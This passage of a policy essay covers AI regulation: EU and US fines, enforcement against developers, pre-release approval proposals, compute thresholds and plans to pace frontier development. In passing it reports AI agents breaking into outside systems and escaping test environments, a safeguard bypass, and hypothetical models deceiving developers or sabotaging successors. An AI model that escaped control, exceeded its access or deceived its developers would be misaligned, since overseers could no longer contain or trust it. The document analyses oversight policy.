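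| AI Act, answers about systems | Giving authorities false or incomplete information | 1% or €7.5 million | National authorities or the AI Office | August 2026 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Breaking the rules for models, misleading the Commission or refusing it access | 3% or €15 million | European Commission | August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Not publishing required documents, not reporting incidents, false statements, or breaking the company's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general | January 2026 |
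| RAISE Act | Not filing required reports, or false statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New York's attorney general | January 2027 |

The maximum EU fine for a large company is a fixed sum or a percentage of revenue, whichever is higher. Under the rules for AI systems, the maximum for a small company is the lower of the two, which would be zero for a start-up without revenue. The rules for AI models make no exception for small companies, so a research company that trains a dangerous model but sells nothing could still be fined up to €15 million, though that is small compared with the cost of training such a model.

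OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. For a company of that size, the maximums compare with the invented developer's $800 million as follows:

| Maximum | With $13 billion of revenue | To exceed $800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 7% of revenue | $910 million | Revenue above $11.4 billion |
| 3% of revenue | $390 million | Revenue above $26.7 billion |
| 1% of revenue | $130 million | Revenue above $80 billion |
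| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | More than 800 violations |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 268 violations |

The EU calculates the maximum fine as a percentage of the previous year's revenue, so it rises quickly for a fast-growing company. At 3%, a developer with $40 billion of revenue could be fined $1.2 billion, enough to deter the hypothetical developer if the Commission were willing to impose the maximum.

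The American maximums are far too low to change behaviour. Even if each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI lost control of its agents counted as a violation of SB 53, the maximum fines would total about $80 million, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down.

A fine also works only if skipping the measure breaks a rule. SB 53 requires companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Developers can be punished under SB 53 for breaking their own frameworks, but a developer that never promised to take the measure could skip it legally. The AI Act goes further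 by requiring developers of the most powerful models to reduce the risks they find.

Because the Act sets a lower maximum fine for misleading answers, a company that expects a 3% fine if it tells the truth about an AI system might prefer to lie and risk another 1%. The rules for models avoid this incentive by setting the maximum at 3% for both offences.

Once a regulator knows about a violation, it no longer needs a huge fine to make up for a low chance of detection. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the AI Office charge companies up to 5% of average daily revenue for each day they fail to comply with its decisions. The charges apply to systems that a company builds on its own model. A company with $13 billion of annual revenue would pay at most about $1.8 million a day, and at that rate it would have paid more than the $200 million it saved after just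 over 16 weeks.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for models on 2 August 2026. It first sent questions about safety, security and training to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

The AI Office's inquiry into the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents is more serious. Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

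*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand any information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. A misleading or incomplete answer can by itself bring a fine of up to 3%.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A European Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The maximum penalty is 3% of revenue. For OpenAI that would be about $390 million based on its 2025 revenue, and more if the Commission decides in 2027.

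The Commission may not get as far as imposing a fine. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers break-ins during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument would be stronger for any model already on sale in Europe, since its developer clearly had duties under the Act. OpenAI could also point out that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when the rules for models already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. Neither problem would apply to a fine for a misleading answer to the October requests.

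Even a strong case would take time. The Commission has to send the company preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has been consulting on the detailed procedure, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

The chance of detection depends partly on staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers took effect. The office also has a secure channel for whistleblowers, which may matter more than the size of its staff, because dozens of employees might know that their company had turned off its monitoring during an internal test, while an outsider would struggle to find out.

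California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, so it may not have required OpenAI to report the July break-in.

### What deters companies

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a state fined a mill, violations across the state fell by about two thirds on average. Almost all of this drop was due to the regulator's reputation, as other mills saw that it was willing to issue fines and became more careful. Non-monetary sanctions, such as warning letters, had no detectable effect.

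The mills had to report their pollution every month, so regulators usually knew about violations and the open question was whether they would act. Regulators are much less likely to know about violations by AI developers. A state that starts fining mills may also be getting stricter in other ways, which would make the fine's effect look larger than it was. But the result suggests that a first fine against one frontier developer could influence the others, even if it were well below the maximum.

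Publicity can have a similar effect. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson (2020) studied press releases that the American workplace safety agency issued about penalties above a certain amount. He compared compliance near workplaces with penalties just above and just below that amount. One press release improved compliance at similar workplaces nearby as much as 210 extra inspections would have. Frontier developers already get plenty of publicity, so an official announcement may add less.

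The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is a test case for high maximum fines combined with slow enforcement. Since May 2018 it has allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside technology companies more than 27,000 popular websites used, for instance to place adverts or count visitors. Many of these companies collect personal data, so websites could reduce their legal risk by dropping them. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of these companies by 15% for visitors from the EU.

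By the end of 2018, the overall drop in websites' use of outside companies had disappeared. The maximum fine was the same as in May, so a likely explanation is that websites had lowered their estimate of the chance of paying it. The drop lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. This fits Becker's condition, though the researchers could not observe what the websites believed, and using fewer outside companies is only a rough measure of obeying the law.

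For AI, both sets of results suggest that a credible chance of a moderate fine may change behaviour more than a large maximum fine that nobody expects to pay.

### When a fine becomes a price

Critics often say that rich companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled at those six centres and stayed high after they dropped the fine. Parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty about being late once they could pay for it.

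The fine was only about $3, so Becker's condition predicts that it would have little effect, but it does not predict the rise in lateness. Something similar could happen at an AI company where engineers take precautions out of conviction, if managers began to compare the price of each precaution with the expected fine. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so that comparison would favour skipping almost any expensive precaution.

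Large fines can look just as ineffective. In 2019, Facebook's shares rose on news that it would pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, over privacy violations. But investors had expected a fine for months, and Facebook had already set aside $3 billion for it. The rise shows that the outcome was no worse than investors had feared, but we can't infer from it how Facebook would have behaved if no fine had been possible.

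One remedy is to set fines that take away the gain from breaking the law. Under the AI Act's rules for AI systems, authorities can consider what a company earned or saved through a violation when they set the fine. But the fine can't exceed the legal maximum, and it has to be larger than the gain to make up for violations that go undetected. If the hypothetical developer gains $200 million from each violation and is caught one time in four, a fine of $200 million would still leave it $150 million ahead on average.

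### Paperwork and competition

Rules that punish companies for missing documents may lead them to write documents without improving safety. SB 53 is open to this objection because a company can comply by publishing a modest framework and following it. OpenAI, which lobbied against the law in 2025, now makes a related point. In August 2026 it asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

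Documents still have some use because they let employees and regulators compare what a company promised with what it did. Under SB 53, a false statement about catastrophic risk is also punishable even if nobody can say how dangerous the model was. A specific duty, such as keeping monitoring on, would require more than paperwork, but it may soon be out of date.

OpenAI's request raised the suspicion that stricter rules might also help large companies against smaller ones. The GDPR study provides some evidence for this. Websites were more likely to drop small technology companies than large ones, and concentration in that market rose by 17% in the first week. But SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, so a stronger version would mostly burden companies that can afford it.

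### Fines and silence

A developer that reports an incident may give the regulator the evidence needed to fine it. Suppose the invented developer has skipped the measure, a small accident follows, and the regulator has a 25% chance of finding out for itself. With a fine of $1 billion, the developer would pay $250 million on average if it stayed silent and the full $1 billion if it reported, so it stays silent.

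A discount can fix this without weakening deterrence. If a developer that reports itself pays only $240 million, reporting is slightly cheaper than staying silent. Skipping the measure still isn't worthwhile, because it saves $200 million but costs at least $240 million. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) proved the general result in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. The regulator also saves the expense of investigating.

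In American aviation, pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days to a system run by NASA usually escape any penalty, although the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The arrangement works partly because the aviation regulator does not run the reporting system.

The AI Act lists self-reporting among the factors that can reduce a fine for AI systems. The article on fines for models doesn't mention self-reporting, but the Commission has to consider the nature and gravity of the violation and could take self-reporting into account. A vague promise of leniency may not persuade a company to report a violation if it also fears lawsuits from victims and state attorneys general, because the Commission can't reduce what the company would owe in those cases.

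### Sanctions on executives

Shareholders pay a company's fines, but managers decide which precautions to take. Suppose a manager owns $100 million of shares in a developer worth $500 billion. An $800 million fine would reduce the value of those shares by about $160,000. With a 25% chance of the fine, the manager's expected loss is $40,000, and a bonus for releasing on time could easily be larger.

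Personal penalties address this directly. Florida is already asking a court to hold Sam Altman personally liable, and some US senators want criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. But it is hard to prove what a particular person knew, since warnings can get lost inside a company, as they did at OpenAI before the July break-in. A law that punished executives only for what they knew might also encourage them to avoid learning about problems.

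Criminal penalties for false statements are easier to apply, because a prosecutor doesn't have to show that a model was unsafe. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, chief executives must certify their companies' financial reports. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false one faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. An AI law could likewise require a named executive to certify, after proper inquiries, that the company had followed its safety framework. Britain's Online Safety Act is narrower, and lets prosecutors charge senior managers whose companies fail to answer the regulator's requests for information.

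Prosecutions of top executives over safety are rare and slow. An explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in 2010. Six years later, a judge sentenced Don Blankenship, the former chief executive, to a year in prison for conspiring to break mine safety rules. The jury had acquitted him of making false statements. A small chance of prison may still worry an executive more than a large chance of a fine that shareholders will pay. But it may also lead good managers to avoid the jobs where safety decisions are hardest.

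### Orders to withdraw a model

A regulator can also threaten a developer's income from a model. *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk from a model, or to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its revenue. If the developer offers its own safety commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

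The hypothetical developer's model earns $1 billion. If the developer skipped the measure and faced a 25% chance of losing all those earnings, its expected loss would be $250 million, which is more than it saved. But an EU order covers only the European market. If a fifth of the earnings came from Europe, the expected loss would be $50 million, and the developer would skip the measure. It would also keep whatever it had earned before the order.

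A recall has little effect on an open model that people have already downloaded. Withdrawing a product also could not have stopped the July tests, which OpenAI ran internally. For such cases, a regulator would need the power to make a company halt an activity, as the fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to do voluntarily.

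## What does requiring approval before release achieve?

A developer facing damages, fines or taxes can still release a dangerous model if it is willing to pay them. Under an approval rule, it can't release the model until it convinces a regulator that the model is safe enough.

Requiring approval works even against a developer that could never pay for the harm. Under strict liability, the hypothetical developer skipped the $200 million safety measure because it had only $10 billion to lose. If a regulator won't approve the model without the measure, the developer can earn $800 million with the measure or nothing without it, so it buys the measure. The regulator can also refuse to approve the model whose 3% risk no measure could reduce.

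An approval rule also reduces the pressure on developers to race. In the earlier example, the measure cost the developer $300 million in sales because a rival released first. If the rival needs approval too, it can't get ahead by skipping the measure. But the rule doesn't help against rivals in countries without one.

The rule still needs a penalty, but a public release is hard to hide. If the regulator is certain to notice, a fine of just over $200 million is enough to make the developer take the measure, compared with $800 million when the chance of a fine was 25%. A weakness in the safety evidence is much easier to hide.

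### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Amodei called for AI rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Frontier models would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws, because it was unclear what to test for, but he now thinks the dangers are clear enough.

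OpenAI had published its own blueprint eight days earlier. It would make federal evaluation mandatory before the most capable models go on sale, but the evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could only recommend changes. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) objects that the rule would be weakest when the center was busiest, and suggests giving the center a limited extension instead.

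Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July, would give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. Developers would pay at least $100,000 a day for refusing access, but they would not need approval to release the model or have to fix anything the agency found, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

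| Proposal or rule | Models covered | Review | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June | Frontier models that companies volunteer | Up to 30 days of cybersecurity testing | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | The most capable models | Mandatory federal evaluation with a deadline | No |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Models from large developers that pass a compute threshold | Company tests and an outside evaluator | Yes, under several possible designs |
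| Secure AI Development Act, July | Models capable of seriously dangerous tasks | 21 days of access for the National Security Agency | No |

Anthropic's proposal resembles aircraft certification less than Amodei's comparison suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of plane until the FAA has certified it, but under the detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, a developer wouldn't need permission for each release. An agency could act if the developer skipped a required report, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

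The framework also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. The agency could be required to go to court for every remedy, or barred from acting on its own view of the risk. These limits would protect companies from political favouritism, but they would also move the burden of proof back to the government, which an approval rule is supposed to avoid.

Congress has passed none of this. In mid-September, senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and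 Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate never voted on the bill, so its defeat is weak evidence of how many senators support it.

State legislatures have been cautious too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

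### Which models need approval?

Most existing rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens of text in its training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens needs about

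$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, just under the threshold of $10^{26}$ in California's SB 53. The estimate leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

Compute thresholds became popular because developers can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts, and regulators can check the figure against records of chips and cloud services. More computation has also generally produced more capable models, and few companies can afford the largest training runs. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a 2025 bill would have had the Department of Energy test every model above $10^{26}$ operations and would have fined companies that didn't comply at least $1 million a day. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called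 the same threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

The threshold now misses many of them. On 4 December Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. A user of the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving them out. Another user replied that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. If so, the threshold would catch the most dangerous models at first, but miss models trained with less compute that later caught up with them.

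Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. Suppose a dangerous capability takes $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations today, and better methods cut that to a third each year. The compute required would fall to the $10^{26}$ threshold after one year and to $10^{25}$, the threshold in Anthropic's framework, after about three. By then, the lower threshold would also cover many harmless models. Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses when working on a task. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute found that letting AI agents use more of this computing power raised their measured capability.

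A threshold based on capability avoids these problems. Warner's July bill covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. But a developer finds out what a model can do only after training and testing it. The developer might therefore avoid the tests, as it might under liability based on capabilities. The words "could be modified" might also cover almost any open model, depending on how much modification a regulator counts.

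Company size is the easiest measure to apply but the least related to danger. Anthropic's framework covers a developer only if it trains models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company that trained a dangerous model for $100 million and gave it away could fall below both financial thresholds.

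Regulators can combine a compute threshold with other criteria. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk, but the European Commission can also designate models below that level. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter to decide which models to review, then choosing precautions based on each model's capabilities. Kaplan's figures are a reason to set that filter low and keep the initial review inexpensive.

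### Who does the testing?

The usual difficulty is that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. Khan points out that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or how far AI has automated its own development. If developers had to prove their models safe without an accepted test, a strict regulator would approve nothing and a lenient one would accept whatever evidence they offered.

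Under OpenAI's blueprint, the federal center would develop its methods with the companies it will evaluate. Some of this is unavoidable because most of the experts work at those companies. But Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, even if the law is neutral. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could test every model itself instead of building a private testing industry. A House draft implied a budget of around $100 million a year for the center, and Khan expects specialists' salaries to be a bigger problem than computing power.

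If private evaluators do the work, a developer may look for a lenient one. Anthropic suggests having the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, paid from a common fund. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides good evidence for this from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors, while others were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut pollution. But measuring smoke is much easier than measuring a model's tendency to escape, so spot checks on AI evaluators might catch less.

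### A model the US government took offline

In June 2026 the US government effectively took two models off the market without ordering a full withdrawal. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Five Democratic senators describe these events in a letter published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

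The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written evidence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls of this kind. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

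White House officials had first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the models' safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). No developer could meet that standard if it were taken literally. On 26 June, OpenAI also limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration.

The senators supported action against dangerous models but objected to secret standards and case-by-case decisions. They feared that customers would switch to Chinese models that nobody could suddenly switch off, and noted that one Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the order, though one share price is weak evidence of lasting damage. The case shows that a government can act quickly without a licensing law, but that companies then have little idea what they must do to restore access to a model. A licensing law could set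 those conditions in advance.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks until OpenAI made changes. China goes further and requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Much of the scrutiny is of political content.

Approval before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall them.

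### Evidence from medicines and aircraft

The best-known success of drug approval was keeping thalidomide off the American market. The sedative caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. At the time, a drug could go on sale automatically if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days, so Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked for more data to restart the 60-day period. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962. OpenAI's blueprint would introduce a similar default for AI.

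The 1962 law also required companies to prove that new drugs worked. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, and concluded that patients lost more than they gained. Drug research became less productive in Britain too, but not by as much, so the law probably caused only part of the fall.

Faster reviews also seem to have done more good than harm. From 1992 the FDA charged companies fees and used the money to hire more reviewers. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. For AI, this suggests paying for enough reviewers before setting tight deadlines.

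A delay that is tolerable for a drug could outlast an AI product's commercial life. Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulation. If the invented developer's model earns its $1 billion evenly over 18 months before a newer model replaces it, a 21-day wait costs about $38 million, a three-month wait costs about $167 million, and a seven-year wait makes the model worthless. Some of this loss falls only on the developer, because customers may keep using an older model or buy from someone else.

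Reviewers can also refuse a safe product or approve a dangerous one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Drug trials normally allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) weighed the harm from both errors and found this limit too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, and too lax for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. The best figure was 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer and below 1.5% for prostate cancer.

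The same trade-off applies to AI. Suppose developers finish ten models a year. Nine are like the invented developer's, and one has the 3% risk that no measure could reduce. The regulator requires the safety measure, wrongly refuses one in ten of the models that have it, and catches the dangerous model four times out of five. Each wrong refusal loses society $700 million of net gain and wastes the $200 million that the developer spent on the measure. On average, the yearly net gain to society is:

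| What developers would do without a review | No review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the measure and release all ten models | $4.0 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Take the measure and release all ten models | $5.8 billion | $5.4 billion |

The review is worth $1.4 billion a year if developers take the measure only because of it. If they would have taken it anyway, for instance because they feared lawsuits, the wrong refusals cost more than the harm the review prevents.

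Approval can also create false confidence. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX and did not fully understand a new flight-control system. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the FAA then kept the plane out of service for 20 months. The FAA relied on Boeing partly because Boeing had the expertise, and an AI regulator would be tempted to rely on developers for the same reason.

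### Do approval rules protect incumbents?

When Amodei's essay came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Strict rules could have this effect because a fixed approval cost takes a larger share of a smaller developer's earnings. If approval costs $20 million per model, it takes 2% of the hypothetical developer's earnings but 40% of the earnings of a start-up whose model brings in $50 million.

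Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that FDA rules severely reduced the research productivity of smaller drug companies. Larger companies also lost some productivity, but gained enough sales from weaker competition to make up for it.

Anthropic's size threshold is a partial answer because it would exempt start-ups, but they would still face the full cost once they grew large enough to compete. Khan compares the required audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at that point. Public funding for the tests would reduce that cost. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* also reports a split between Anthropic and other large technology companies over a proposal to require independent evaluations every four months. If such rules reliably protected incumbents, more of them would probably support the proposal.

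### Models used inside the company

Requiring approval before release would not have covered the internal test behind the July break-in, and it could make internal risks worse. A developer that is waiting for approval, or doesn't expect to get it, can still use its best model to write code and do research, possibly without anyone outside knowing what the model can do.

Warner's July bill applies only before a model enters commerce. OpenAI's blueprint applies only before public release, although it would add regular outside assessments covering powerful models in internal use. Anthropic's framework would require a risk report every six months that covers internal models if they are substantially riskier than the ones on sale. But companies would have to report a loss of control as an incident only if it caused death or injury, or if it met another definition, such as deceiving the developer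 to get around its controls. It is not clear that the July break-in would have qualified.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), dozens of organisations asked for models to be examined more before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally. It is hard to decide when internal deployment starts. A regulator can't require test results before anyone runs a model, because testing means running it. Testing can also be risky, since OpenAI's models escaped during a test. A rule for the testing stage would have to cover the conditions of the test, such as isolation and monitoring, or limit development itself.

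Regular inspections avoid the need to choose a single moment for review. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, would require two independent audits a year whether or not a company released anything, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to go further by embedding outside evaluators who would see much of what its own risk staff see.

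Giving outside researchers access to an AI company doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. A regulator with a legal right to the full report could at least check whether the evidence supported the conclusions.

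## Can the pace of AI development be limited?

An approval rule controls when a developer may release a model, but the developer can still build stronger models and use them internally. Pacing rules would slow down the development of those models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when companies in a country, or across the world, develop AI above a given level of capability. They write for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress.

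Most pacing proposals are a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which help build even better ones. This is already happening to some extent. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Fist and Khan report in *should we pace ai self improvement* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on pacing.

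A ban would forbid some kind of AI outright, and a pause would stop development for a while. Pacing would let development continue, but more slowly. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks pacing is more promising than a pause but complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, takes it to mean a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Others who talk about pacing want to stop AI research as soon as possible. Support for pacing in general is therefore weak evidence of support for any particular rule.

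### Four ways to slow down

Lifland and colleagues proposed four options in August 2026, starting with the easiest to carry out.

The easiest way to limit the pace of AI development is to temporarily pause improvements to frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. A government could, for example, make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, so that they could earn more only by serving customers better. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, because any large training run would break the rule, but a company might train on chips that the inspectors didn't know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, also warns that if a pause stopped only training runs, researchers would keep finding better methods and then use them all at once when training resumed.

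A more lasting option is to set minimum shares of an AI company's computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish all the code and results from its safety share, with limited exceptions. Publication usually makes safety research less profitable, but here it would also discourage the company from using its safety share to make its models more capable, because rivals could read how it did so.

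*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check how companies divide their computing power. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research, and an outside auditor would verify the report. In the paper's hypothetical example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to about 20% after the change, while serving customers rises from 19% to about 51%.

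A company could evade such a rule by renting chips elsewhere or by mislabelling its research. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 15% for capability research might really be using 21%. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful work as capability research to make mislabelling harder, but this would also penalise some real safety work.

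Even if companies obeyed a limit on the share of computing power they use for capability research, they could offset it by adding chips. A company that cut that share from 64% to 20% but tripled its number of chips would do almost as much capability research as before. The regulator would therefore have to keep lowering the limit. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure models' capabilities and adjust the shares accordingly.

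It is also unclear whether computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take it from either. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well improves either result by at most one percentage point. These results seem to count against slowing down, although the model cannot test a long slowdown because its regulator has to keep every delay within a fixed limit.

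Instead of minimum shares, a government could let companies automate AI research only with older models, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could still sell a new model at once, but it couldn't immediately use the model to build the next one. People would also have longer to study each model before it could sabotage the training of its successor.

Auditors would need much the same logs to check which models were running inside the company. A company could get around the rule by renting a rival's newest model for its research. It could also keep improving an old model and claim that the training had ended long ago. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post also said it is hard to tell when training ends, and worried that capabilities would build up without real-world evidence of how the models behave.

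The most ambitious option is a maximum level of risk, judged by outside assessors. Lifland and colleagues give the example of less than a 1% existential risk per month, meaning the risk of human extinction or something similarly permanent. A company could then advance quickly if it had strong evidence of safety, and companies would have a reason to adopt safer methods together even if those methods were ten times less efficient. But 1% a month is a lot. A company that ran exactly that risk for a year would have a

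$$1-0.99^{12} \approx 11\%$$

chance of causing such a catastrophe. If five companies each ran it independently, the chance would be about 45%.

As with approval before release, the assessors would have no agreed method, and a company could look for lenient assessors or withhold awkward evidence. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI companies still lack features standard in other industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. Lifland and colleagues called the risk limit ideal in August but admitted that a government could abuse it or apply it badly. By November the AI Futures Project was arguing against basing the pace of development on safety assessments for now, and preferred a cap on computing power for capability research.

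### Amodei's speed limit

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November, he proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Three of these principles extend the approval rules he had proposed in June. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, governments or licensed testers would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee.

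The other two principles concern speed. Companies would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The government could also block the training or use of models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

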